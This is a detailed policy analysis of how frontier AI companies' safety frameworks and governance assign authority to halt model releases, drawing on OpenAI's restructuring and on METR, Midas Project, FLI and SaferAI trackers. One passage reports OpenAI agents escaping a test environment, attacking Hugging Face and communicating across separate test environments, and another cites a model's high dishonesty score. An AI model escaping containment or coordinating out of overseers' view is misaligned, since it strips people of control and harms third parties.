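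| Put the mission first | Directors must consider only the mission on safety and security, but can weigh investors' interests on other matters |
| Keep nonprofit control | The foundation appoints every Group director and can remove them, but other shareholders can remove some too |
| Create strong oversight | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and the attorneys general hold regular meetings with directors and executives |
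| Uphold past commitments | The Group adopted OpenAI's Charter as its principles, but did not write the Charter's commitments into its certificate of incorporation |
| Vet leaders for conflicts of interest | Most Group directors must be independent, but the Group's own board decides who qualifies |

The compilers lost most clearly on the profit caps. Under the old rules, an early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The Midas Project said after the restructuring that the caps had entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows. That would be true only if future profits were enormous. thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, shares the complaint but calls a calculation that values the company at $30.9 trillion "deeply silly". The foundation's guaranteed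 26% stake may be worth more than a claim on profits that may never exist. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the old caps or the new warrant (the right to extra shares) for outsiders to tell which arrangement is better.

The foundation holds a 26% stake, but it appoints the directors through special voting rights that don't depend on the size of that stake. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", but that figure describes shares of the profits, not control over the board. The foundation can remove directors, and shareholders can also do so by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes against, the other holders, with 74%, would need about 90% of their own shares to reach two-thirds. Microsoft held 27% at the time, so it and the foundation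 could together block such a vote.

The new safety rules go further than a reader of the Files in June 2025 might have expected. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. This power matters because OpenAI's framework lets its leadership override the company's internal safety advisers. When OpenAI (2024) set up the committee, Altman was a member and it only made recommendations to the full board.

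It is less clear what counts as a safety or security decision. Not For Private Gain notes that a September 2024 document, which OpenAI has not published, apparently defines the committee's powers. Claims Journal (2026) adds that neither the foundation's mission nor the Group's explicitly mentions safety. Directors who must consider only the mission could therefore dispute whether it requires caution at all. The Charter makes this harder to dispute because it lists long-term safety among its principles, but its commitments would bind the directors more firmly if they were in the certificate.

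The nonprofit also lost the power to decide not to commercialise AGI, which it had because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The new deal gives Microsoft access through 2032, including to AGI models, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025).

OpenAI's concessions should not be credited to The OpenAI Files. OpenAI had already promised in May 2025 to keep nonprofit control, and its own advisory commission also recommended it, as Newsday reported. The attorneys general had legal power over the outcome, while The OpenAI Files could only add to the public pressure.

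### The new structure in practice

By September 2026 there was some evidence of how the foundation used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up releases "many other times". He also said nobody had pushed back. This is some of the best public evidence on effective authority at any AI company, although Kolter was describing his own committee and the public doesn't know which models he meant.

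The same review found no public sign that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. The committee's members are part-time directors, who can hardly follow a company of OpenAI's size without help. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. As early as May, OpenAI staff had noticed agents from separate test environments communicating with each other. It is unknown whether anyone told the committee. The power to halt a release would have done little here, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests.

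Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so they have to supervise themselves. The agreements required OpenAI to name a second director, besides Kolter, who would sit only on the foundation's board. It had not done so when Not For Private Gain wrote its review. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with government experience, will join its board and the safety committee. He will observe the Group's board without a vote.

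In its research on conflicts of interest, *The OpenAI Files* identified three directors, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, whose businesses were OpenAI customers or could gain from its success. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* drew on this research to argue that four of the Group's eight directors plausibly didn't qualify as independent. If so, the Group would have lacked the independent majority that the agreements require. Directors whose businesses buy from OpenAI aren't necessarily pliant, but a board should not be the only judge of its own members' independence.

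### One company and no baseline

The Files give readers nothing to compare OpenAI with. The number of sources, over 200, may partly reflect how much attention OpenAI attracts. If two companies each committed ten similar offences, and journalists uncovered eight at the first and two at the second, a dossier on the first would list four times as many offences as a dossier on the second. The compilers cannot correct for this because they did not examine any other company as thoroughly.

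How much this matters depends on the claim. A critic can show that OpenAI broke its own promise, as with the profit caps, using only the promise and the company's later conduct. But to show that OpenAI's culture is unusually reckless, the critic needs to know what insiders at other companies would report. Most readers will probably come away believing the claim about culture, even though the Files support it only weakly.

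The strongest argument for The OpenAI Files is that it records conduct that scores for frameworks leave out. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The OpenAI Files adds that Altman had signed documents allowing OpenAI to take the equity, although he said he hadn't known about the scheme. An employee who could lose equity for speaking out might well keep quiet about a dangerous release. SaferAI, which ranked OpenAI second, had no way to count such an episode in its scores.

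That defence works well against SaferAI and less well against FLI, which covers how every company it grades treats whistleblowers. AI Lab Watch had also scored non-disparagement agreements in 2024. The claims about what the board knew are harder to fit into any of the three scorecards. A scorecard could include an indicator for whether directors learn of a release in time to stop it, but for most companies the coder would have no evidence.

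FLI also surveys companies to get their side. Nolan asked OpenAI to comment on the Files and got no response, and OpenAI later sent Johnston legal demands. The compilers aren't to blame for OpenAI's silence, but they could have added its later actions. Their home page as of June 2025 includes neither the delays that Kolter described nor the attack on Hugging Face. A scorecard with fixed indicators would have had to cover both in its next edition, whether that raised or lowered the grade.

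## METR's Common Elements and the Seoul Tracker: recording what companies have promised

The OpenAI Files took months to compile and covers one company. Checking whether a company has made a particular promise takes far less time, so two trackers can cover every developer with a safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR sorts passages from the frameworks by subject without ranking the companies. For the Seoul Tracker, The Midas Project checks whether companies kept the promise they made at the Seoul summit.

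### How METR sorts the frameworks

The first edition of METR's Common Elements, published in August 2024, covered three frameworks. The latest edition, published on 9 December 2025, covers twelve, from the same companies that SaferAI scored for quality.

METR looks for nine elements in each framework. Some are technical, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and security for model weights, and four concern authority. For each element, METR lists the companies whose policies include it and quotes the relevant passages, usually followed by the matching parts of the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53.

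| Element | Policies that include it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability, including internal and external oversight | 12 | Cohere's chief executive delegates the final say on whether a product is ready to the chief scientist |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Amazon will not deploy a model past a critical threshold until it has appropriate safeguards |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Microsoft will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce |
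| Updating the policy | 12 | Magic's board must approve any change to the thresholds that trigger its testing |

Rules for updating a framework matter because anyone who can amend it can remove an inconvenient limit before a release. METR counts both Anthropic and Naver as having the element on updating. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR used, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Naver writes only that it will keep its framework up to date.

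### From a clause to a category

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee is responsible for "making deployment go/no-go decisions, informed by SAG's recommendations". SAG, the Safety Advisory Group, is a body of internal advisers. METR lists this clause under conditions for halting deployment and counts OpenAI among the nine companies that have such conditions.

However, the clause identifies who decides and sets no condition, so it would fit better under accountability. OpenAI does set a condition elsewhere, when it promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but METR quotes that promise under capability thresholds. OpenAI therefore belongs among the nine, but the accountability section doesn't identify who decides there. It states only that OpenAI has "clear roles and responsibilities" and refers readers to an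 appendix.

METR lists Cohere's clause about its chief scientist under accountability. Cohere identifies who can refuse a release but not when that person must refuse, and it is the only one of the twelve companies for which METR finds no conditions for halting either deployment or development. METR credits Google DeepMind with both kinds of halting condition, but the passage it quotes on accountability is about sharing information with governments and other outsiders, and doesn't identify anyone who makes decisions.

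The count of twelve out of twelve for accountability is therefore easy to misread. In the passages METR quotes there, only Meta, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon clearly say who approves a release, and Meta says just "a leadership team". Naver may be a fifth, since its board or risk management committee makes the final decision on risks that a working group brings to it.

### What a yes or no leaves out

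Deciding whether a promise is present leaves a coder less room for judgment than a SaferAI scorer has in choosing among seven values, but it still leaves some. METR counts NVIDIA as having conditions for halting development because NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without explaining what would make a pause necessary. G42 writes that it must pause further development if it can't reach the required level of security. METR records these very different promises the same way.

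METR doesn't list Magic under halting deployment, although Magic says it will require safeguards before making a model widely available if its tests show dangerous capabilities. A more generous coder would add Magic, bringing that list to ten companies. A stricter one would remove NVIDIA from the list for halting development, leaving seven. Neither change matters much, because METR doesn't turn the counts into scores and readers can check the quotations themselves.

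Adding up METR's entries would produce a rather useless ranking, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft would all tie for first with nine elements out of nine. SaferAI's scores for the same six companies range from 18% to 34%. METR's table shows which promises are missing and is a good index to those that exist, but it doesn't show which company made the stronger promise.

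METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023 and acknowledges that it has since advised developers on them. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them. If METR ranked the frameworks, it might have to rank some that it had helped to shape. METR warns readers of its separate list of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, not to take inclusion as an endorsement.

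The table's age is now a bigger problem than its bias. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all replaced the frameworks METR quotes, and xAI (2025) issued a new one on 30 December, three weeks after METR's edition. The entries on halting development probably need the most revision. Axios reports that FLI's reviewers found weakened or abandoned pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These four are half of the companies METR lists under halting development. OpenAI's entry is less out of date than the others because METR and FLI's reviewers used the same version of its framework.

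### The Seoul Tracker

Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a framework by 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the promise.

The Seoul commitments required more than publishing a document. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, companies had to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would stay within them. They also had to keep investing in safety testing and explain how governments, civil society and the public took part in their risk assessments.

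The Midas Project's test is strict because it counts a company that misses one component the same as a company that does nothing. Meta had published a framework and Mistral had not, yet both are among the ten that fell short. The tally therefore doesn't show which companies partly kept their promise.

The tracker's letter grades help distinguish among the companies that fell short. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. If all six were among the ten that fell short, as seems likely, the other four had done enough to earn a better grade. But grading requires judgment that a yes/no test mostly avoids. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and how much to lower a grade for vagueness is a matter of opinion.

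Even deciding whether a company has published a framework can be difficult. METR's list covers twenty companies, including four that joined after the summit. An early version lists eleven companies with published policies and seven without, and describes the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework about AI that runs on its devices. Both kept the promise if any document on AI safety counts, but at least IBM did not if the document has to address severe risks.

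The promise also allows companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. A company could therefore keep its promise and still fail a test of whether it has *publicly* done so.

For decision authority, the greater weakness is that a company could meet every component in Computer Weekly's account without naming the person who approves a release. It could also publish a framework and reserve the right not to follow it. Google warned in its framework at the time that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

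### xAI's draft and its missed deadline

xAI published a draft in February 2025. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, describes it as mostly placeholders. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it, as The Midas Project pointed out and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. xAI (2025) finally released a finished framework on 20 August.

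The framework came a little over three months after xAI's own deadline in May. Gallagher describes it as six months past xAI's "self-imposed deadline", but that is the delay from the Seoul deadline in February.

The early version of METR's list includes xAI among the companies with published policies but labels its document a draft. The Midas Project counted xAI among the companies that had fallen short. Both were right, because METR was recording which documents existed and The Midas Project was judging whether companies had kept a promise. xAI has had a finished framework since August 2025, but it missed the deadline. A tracker should record both facts with their dates, so that a company gets credit for publishing and the delay stays on record.

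The August document would change xAI's result from no to yes on a simple test of whether the company has published a framework, even though FLI recorded that the document names nobody responsible for deployment decisions.

### Tracking changes and broken promises

The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, a dashboard of changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Companies don't always announce changes, so someone has to keep checking the policies.

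In early 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website several commitments it had made to the Biden administration in 2023, including sharing information about managing AI risks and researching bias. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the company appeared to have given no notice. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Deleting a commitment from a web page doesn't by itself prove that a company has abandoned it.

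Watchtower's entry on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 records a clearer weakening, the loss of the company's promise to pause. A tracker that recorded only whether Anthropic had published a framework would have shown no change. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher finds this framework, which is legally binding, much thinner than the voluntary scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

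Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. A strict promise could be worse than a looser one if it gives a company a reason to misread its own tests. But after the change, outsiders can no longer point to a fixed condition and ask why the company did not pause.

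A broken promise is much easier to catch when the promise sets fixed conditions. A week after xAI published its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but the criterion, as METR quotes it, contains no such exception, so on a plain reading xAI broke its own rule.

The case against Google is weaker. In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised a further risk assessment whenever a model's performance increased materially. It first told The Midas Project that the assessment of the earlier model applied, then added that it had carried out more safety tests before the launch. Google may have kept its promise, which doesn't mention publishing the assessment. Gallagher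 has good reason to want the results, because outsiders can't tell without them.

OpenAI's case is a dispute over the wording of its framework. The company classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release. Her account of the three cases includes the companies' explanations but not who approved the releases.

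xAI was the easiest to catch because it had published a number. A company that promises only to keep risk "appropriate" gives a tracker very little to catch, so a list of violations can make a vague company look better than a precise one. Gallagher sees the same problem with outside audits. She expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

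## Who can stop a release: five companies as the scorecards code them

Outsiders can sometimes show that a company broke a promise about a model. They rarely learn who approved the release, but it is easier to find out whose job it was to decide. The fullest comparison is the grading sheet on safety frameworks that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent its reviewers in June 2026, which summarises who decides, advises, audits and oversees at each company. SaferAI scores the same roles in percentages, first in its ratings of July 2025 and then in the paper by Stelling and colleagues, which they revised in March 2026.

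The invented case from earlier is a useful test of these rules. A safety team asks for a three-month delay because a new model would help someone make a pathogen, but the chief executive wants to release it next week.

### Anthropic

FLI coded version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 29 April 2026. Under it, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The chief executive makes the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. After the two approve a Risk Report, which contains the assessment, they share it and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that appoints some of the directors.

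Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the chief executive and the officer can't approve the Risk Report alone, and the board and the trust must both give explicit approval. In all other situations, FLI finds it unclear whether the board or the trust has a veto.

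If Anthropic's chief executive wanted to release the pathogen model because a rival already sold something similar, he would need approval from the board and the trust, but he would only have to inform them if he judged the safeguards good enough. He therefore has a reason to prefer the second justification, and FLI's entry doesn't cover who judges whether the competitor argument played a major role. The entry also doesn't make clear whether a model released between Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are published every three to six months, needs new approval.

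The officer's power is uncertain too. FLI writes in one entry that the chief executive has the last word, but in another it describes the normal procedure as approval by "just the CEO and RSO", which suggests that both must agree. Under version 2.2, which Stelling and colleagues scored, the two made the final decision together. The officer can block the pathogen model if Anthropic still requires both approvals, but otherwise can only advise. Stelling and colleagues were also unsure whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them.

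They scored version 2.2 at 75% for both its executive risk officer and the trust's oversight, but only 25% for a board risk committee and 10% for a committee that advises management. The trust scored high partly because it received the decision and the supporting report before Anthropic deployed a model. FLI records only that the trust now gets regular briefings, and gets the decision "promptly" after the Risk Report is approved. That could still be before a release, but if the trust heard about the pathogen model a day after launch, it would have lost its best chance to object.

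Stein-Perlman has doubts about the trust because stockholders can apparently change or abolish it. FLI records that this takes a supermajority, and that the required share of votes grows as the trust gains power over the board. That makes the trust harder to remove in a dispute over one release, but it doesn't mean the trust could stop that release.

### OpenAI

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group receives one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and leadership can approve or reject its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then reverse leadership's decision or order a different course.

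Stelling and colleagues quote two clauses that strengthen leadership's position. One makes leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". The other lets leadership decide without the advisory group's participation, which goes further than a power to override the group, because a chief executive has to hear a recommendation before rejecting it.

In the pathogen case, OpenAI's leadership could therefore release the model against advice, or without any advice. The committee could reverse the decision only if it found out in time. FLI records that the committee receives information about processes and decisions, but does not record when. The committee also seems badly placed to control internal use. OpenAI told FLI that outside testing of its flagship model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

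SaferAI's scores for OpenAI, which relies on committees, are nearly the reverse of its scores for Anthropic, which relies on a named officer and a trust. In July 2025, according to a Future of Life Institute table, OpenAI got 90% each for its advisory committee and its board committee, but 0% for an executive risk officer and 0% for oversight by any body outside the board.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. This is the best evidence of how OpenAI's rule works in practice, but neither organisation's coding reflects it. SaferAI scores only the text, and FLI's entry on OpenAI's oversight cites only the framework. The sheets contain nothing comparable for the other four companies, which could be because their boards never intervened or because nobody has questioned their directors under oath.

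### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, allows a model's release only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't define that function. FLI found no named decision-maker, executive risk officer, audit function or board committee in the framework, although Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization".

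In version 2.0, Google named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council. Stelling and colleagues report that version 3.0 replaced these names with the generic phrase, so they lowered Google's score for advice and challenge. Google's score for governing bodies outside the board fell from 50% in July 2025 to 10% in the paper.

FLI's entry on version 3.1 still lists the old councils. It labels them as coming from version 2.0, but a reviewer in a hurry could easily conclude that they decide on releases today. A misplaced number in the list also makes the Responsibility and Safety Council look like two bodies.

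Even version 2.0 didn't establish who could stop a release. Google listed the councils, joined by "and/or", as examples of bodies that approved its response plans, so approval by one of them might have been enough. The 90% that SaferAI gave Google's advisory committee in July 2025 therefore didn't reliably indicate how much power the councils had. In 2024, Stein-Perlman had asked Google what that power was and got no official answer.

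An outsider can't tell who would receive the safety team's recommendation on the pathogen model or who could act on it. FLI recommends that Google establish clear decision-making authority, and says it remains unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives. Google may have a good answer, and the councils may still meet, but Google can now bypass or dissolve them without violating its framework.

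### Meta

In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with version 2, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields when needed. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then decides whether to ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release.

FLI also writes in the same entry that deployment takes place "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". This leaves it unclear whether the director can approve a model alone, but it matters more whether the director can refuse one. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so if either can approve the pathogen model, the director's refusal would not stop it.

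Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance, but FLI found no statement that it has power over development or deployment. One reviewer listed the board's lack of power over deployment among the framework's faults.

The reporting channel has a related weakness. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. The reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thought the company should not have released the pathogen model would be complaining to the people who may have approved it. At Anthropic, one of the executives who can receive such reports must not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

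Older codings of Meta are less specific about who decides. In December 2025, METR found that the earlier framework mentioned only "a leadership team". Naming two people is an improvement because outsiders now know whom to hold responsible. But it doesn't give anyone outside management the power to stop a release, and a Chief AI Officer is presumably also expected to release new models.

### xAI

xAI names nobody. FLI coded its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 and found no explanation of how the company decides on deployment or who is responsible. It also found no advisory, audit or oversight body. xAI can restrict some functions to trusted users and shut down systems temporarily, but it reserves the right to put a model's benefits ahead of its benchmark results.

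SaferAI agrees with FLI on this point and scored xAI's go/no-go protocol at 10% both in July 2025 and in the paper. METR is also right to count xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, because a company can publish a limit without appointing anyone to enforce it. When Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty, for example, outsiders could compare its result with the limit but had no named person to ask why xAI released it.

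SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, six months after the date of this framework. A parent company's board might be able to stop a release, but FLI records the purchase and does not discuss what power SpaceX's directors have over xAI's models.

### The five codings side by side

The table combines these codings with the dates and versions of the frameworks. FLI's evidence runs to 3 June 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
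|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework coded by FLI, July 2026** | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| Who decides | Chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership | An unnamed "governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named |
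| Who can reverse the decision | Unclear, but board and trust must approve in one case | Safety and Security Committee | Nobody named | Nobody named; board's power not specified | Nobody named |
| Grade for Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| **SaferAI, July 2025** | | | | | |
| Go/no-go protocol | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk governance overall | 48% | 38% | 16% | 15% | 23% |
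| **Framework coded by Stelling and colleagues and METR** | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 2025 | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| Risk governance overall, SaferAI, March 2026 | 49% | 35% | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| Halting conditions, METR, December 2025 | Deployment and development | Deployment and development | Deployment and development | Deployment and development | Deployment only |

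OpenAI is the only one of the five companies where someone outside management has a clearly stated power to reverse an ordinary release decision. Neither FLI's letter grades nor SaferAI's go/no-go scores reflect this. FLI grades Anthropic higher than OpenAI, and SaferAI gave both Anthropic and Meta higher go/no-go scores than OpenAI in July 2025.

### How xAI came out ahead of OpenAI

In July 2025, SaferAI scored xAI 40% and OpenAI 28% on decision-making. A year later, FLI's reviewers complained that xAI had no defined decision-making authority. xAI had replaced its draft framework in the meantime, but that explains only part of the contradiction.

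xAI lost 18.75 points because the final framework was worded more vaguely. This turned its unrounded lead of 12.5 points over OpenAI's July score into a deficit of about 6.

But changing the criteria was also enough to reverse the order, even when comparing the same versions. xAI's draft already scored 40 points lower than OpenAI's framework on the go/no-go protocol alone.

SaferAI and FLI never disagreed about who decides. SaferAI gave both versions of xAI's protocol the same score on that question, so the apparent conflict comes entirely from the two groups' different criteria. The version affects only the combined score.

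OpenAI's score also changed, even though its framework didn't. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for its go/no-go protocol, up from 50% in July. They don't list OpenAI among the companies with 10% or less for incident procedures, so it probably has at least 25% there. Even with zeros on the other two criteria, its decision-making score would be (75 + 25) / 4, or 25%, ahead of xAI's 21%.

### The last word at OpenAI and at Anthropic

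FLI recommends that OpenAI "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". Its recommendations for Anthropic cover pause commitments, risk thresholds, prevention and military use, but not the chief executive's authority to make the final decision. If the chief executives of both companies can release a model that their safety staff want to hold back, FLI needs to justify recommending this change only to OpenAI.

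There are two good arguments for treating Anthropic more leniently. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions, whereas OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. And if Anthropic needs the officer's signature as well as the chief executive's, it already has the internal veto that FLI wants OpenAI to create.

Anthropic also has the stronger check when a company uses its competitors' actions to justify its own. Its board and trust, which include people outside management, must approve any Risk Report in which that argument plays a major role. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases if it acknowledges this publicly, keeps the overall risk of severe harm from rising and still has stronger protections than the others do. OpenAI's rule is more transparent to the public, but FLI doesn't list board approval among OpenAI's conditions.

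For an ordinary release, however, the comparison favours OpenAI. Its committee can reverse any decision by leadership, while FLI doesn't know whether Anthropic's board or trust can do the same. OpenAI also has a standing group that reviews every covered model. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic, under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, asked for feedback on the conclusions of its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer but had no permanent advisory committee.

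FLI may have objected only to OpenAI because Anthropic has no such committee. OpenAI's framework shows that the company can override its advisory group, but Anthropic's equivalent power is not visible because it has no group to override. Criticising only OpenAI would give companies a reason to avoid creating formal safety advisers.

FLI's different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore justified only if Anthropic's officer has a real veto or if the companies' conduct warrants it. FLI's own sheet does not establish whether the officer has a veto, and FLI should have asked Anthropic whether the officer, the board or the trust can block a release in every case. On conduct, Kolter's testimony about delayed models is evidence in OpenAI's favour.

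FLI's advice to OpenAI may also be too simple. If leadership could no longer override the advisory group, the group would in effect decide on releases, but its members work for OpenAI, and leadership might replace them or press them to agree. It would be harder to get around a rule that sends any rejected recommendation to the Safety and Security Committee before the release. In the pathogen case, the chief executive would have to persuade people he can't dismiss.

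### Two rankings from July 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI both ranked the five companies in July 2025. FLI gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76, xAI 1.23 and Meta 1.06. SaferAI's order was Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI.

FLI and SaferAI rank eight of the ten pairs of companies in the same order. The other two pairs both include Meta, which FLI ranks last and SaferAI ranks third.

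The scorecards rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently mostly because some grade the text of a company's policy and others grade a broader record. Stelling and colleagues, for example, mark Google down for wording like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the ranks. SaferAI puts Meta ahead by only two percentage points, which a few scoring decisions could reverse. FLI puts Google ahead by 0.70 grade points, the difference between a C- and a D.

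SaferAI puts Meta four percentage points ahead of xAI, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) puts xAI ahead by only 0.17. Timing may also have helped xAI. FLI finished scoring in early July 2025 and did not take Grok 4 into account, so it could not penalise xAI for releasing that model without a model card. xAI's lead at FLI had shrunk to 0.07 by December, and in the July 2026 edition Meta was ahead, 1.32 to 0.65. By then Meta had published its new framework and answered FLI's survey, while xAI had failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition.

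SaferAI's overall ranking is misleading about which companies have checks on management's authority over releases. In July 2025, SaferAI ranked Meta third overall but last on governance, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, in that order. Meta owed its overall position to its scores on finding, analysing and treating risks.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI can differ even when both are mainly judging written frameworks rather than conduct. In December 2025, FLI gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade for Safety Frameworks, a C+. SaferAI scored them 34%, 33% and 20%. FLI's letter grades may hide a gap between the three companies' averages, but its reviewers may also have thought better of Google's framework than SaferAI's scorers did.

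### Scores that changed without a new framework

SaferAI's scores also show how much raters can vary. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both predate the July 2025 ratings, and Stelling and colleagues later scored the same versions. Some scores still moved by 25 points:

| Company and criterion | July 2025 | Paper, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: go/no-go protocol | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI: people who can challenge management | 75% | 50% |
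| OpenAI: external auditors | 75% | 50% |
| Anthropic: risk owners | 25% | 50% |
| Anthropic: incident procedures | 75% | 50% |
| Anthropic: risk reporting to management and the board | 50% | 75% |

The scorers may have had good reasons for these changes. Reviewing all twelve companies together for the paper may have made their scoring more consistent. But if the text stayed the same, the changes must come from how they read or applied the criteria. A 25-point change on one criterion may therefore not mean that a company has improved, even though SaferAI aims to keep its method fixed.

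Combined scores change less than individual ones because individual changes can cancel out. Anthropic's decision-making score was 44% both times because its gain on risk owners offset its loss on incident procedures. Its overall governance score rose by one point, and OpenAI's fell by three.

Readers who want to know who can stop a release need the individual criteria, but raters disagree most on those, so the quotations behind the scores matter more here than the scores. Raters can debate whether OpenAI's protocol deserves 50% or 75%, but the clause that gives leadership the final decision is fairly clear.

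Some inconsistencies are probably editing errors. Stelling and colleagues give governance scores of 35% for OpenAI and 16% for xAI in their results, but 39% and 19% in their discussion. The discussion may contain figures from an earlier round of scoring. OpenAI is well ahead of xAI in both sets of scores.

### What a missing name means

When a company doesn't name a decision-maker, FLI's reviewers decide how much that lowers the grade, SaferAI gives a low score, and METR can still mark accountability as present. All three can be right about the same document, but none of their assessments shows that nobody decides. For example, SaferAI's 10% is a fair score for what xAI published, but it doesn't describe how the company works, since someone there approved Grok 4.

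The law may not require companies to say publicly who approves a release. California's SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The provisions that FLI quotes don't expressly require the framework to name who decides. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must clearly "define, assign and document" responsibilities for severe risks at every level, but a company can document something without publishing it. A regulator in Brussels could know who approves Google's models without the public knowing.

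### Codings that newer frameworks have overtaken

Several of these codings describe rules that the companies have since replaced, and even the newest FLI edition is not always up to date.

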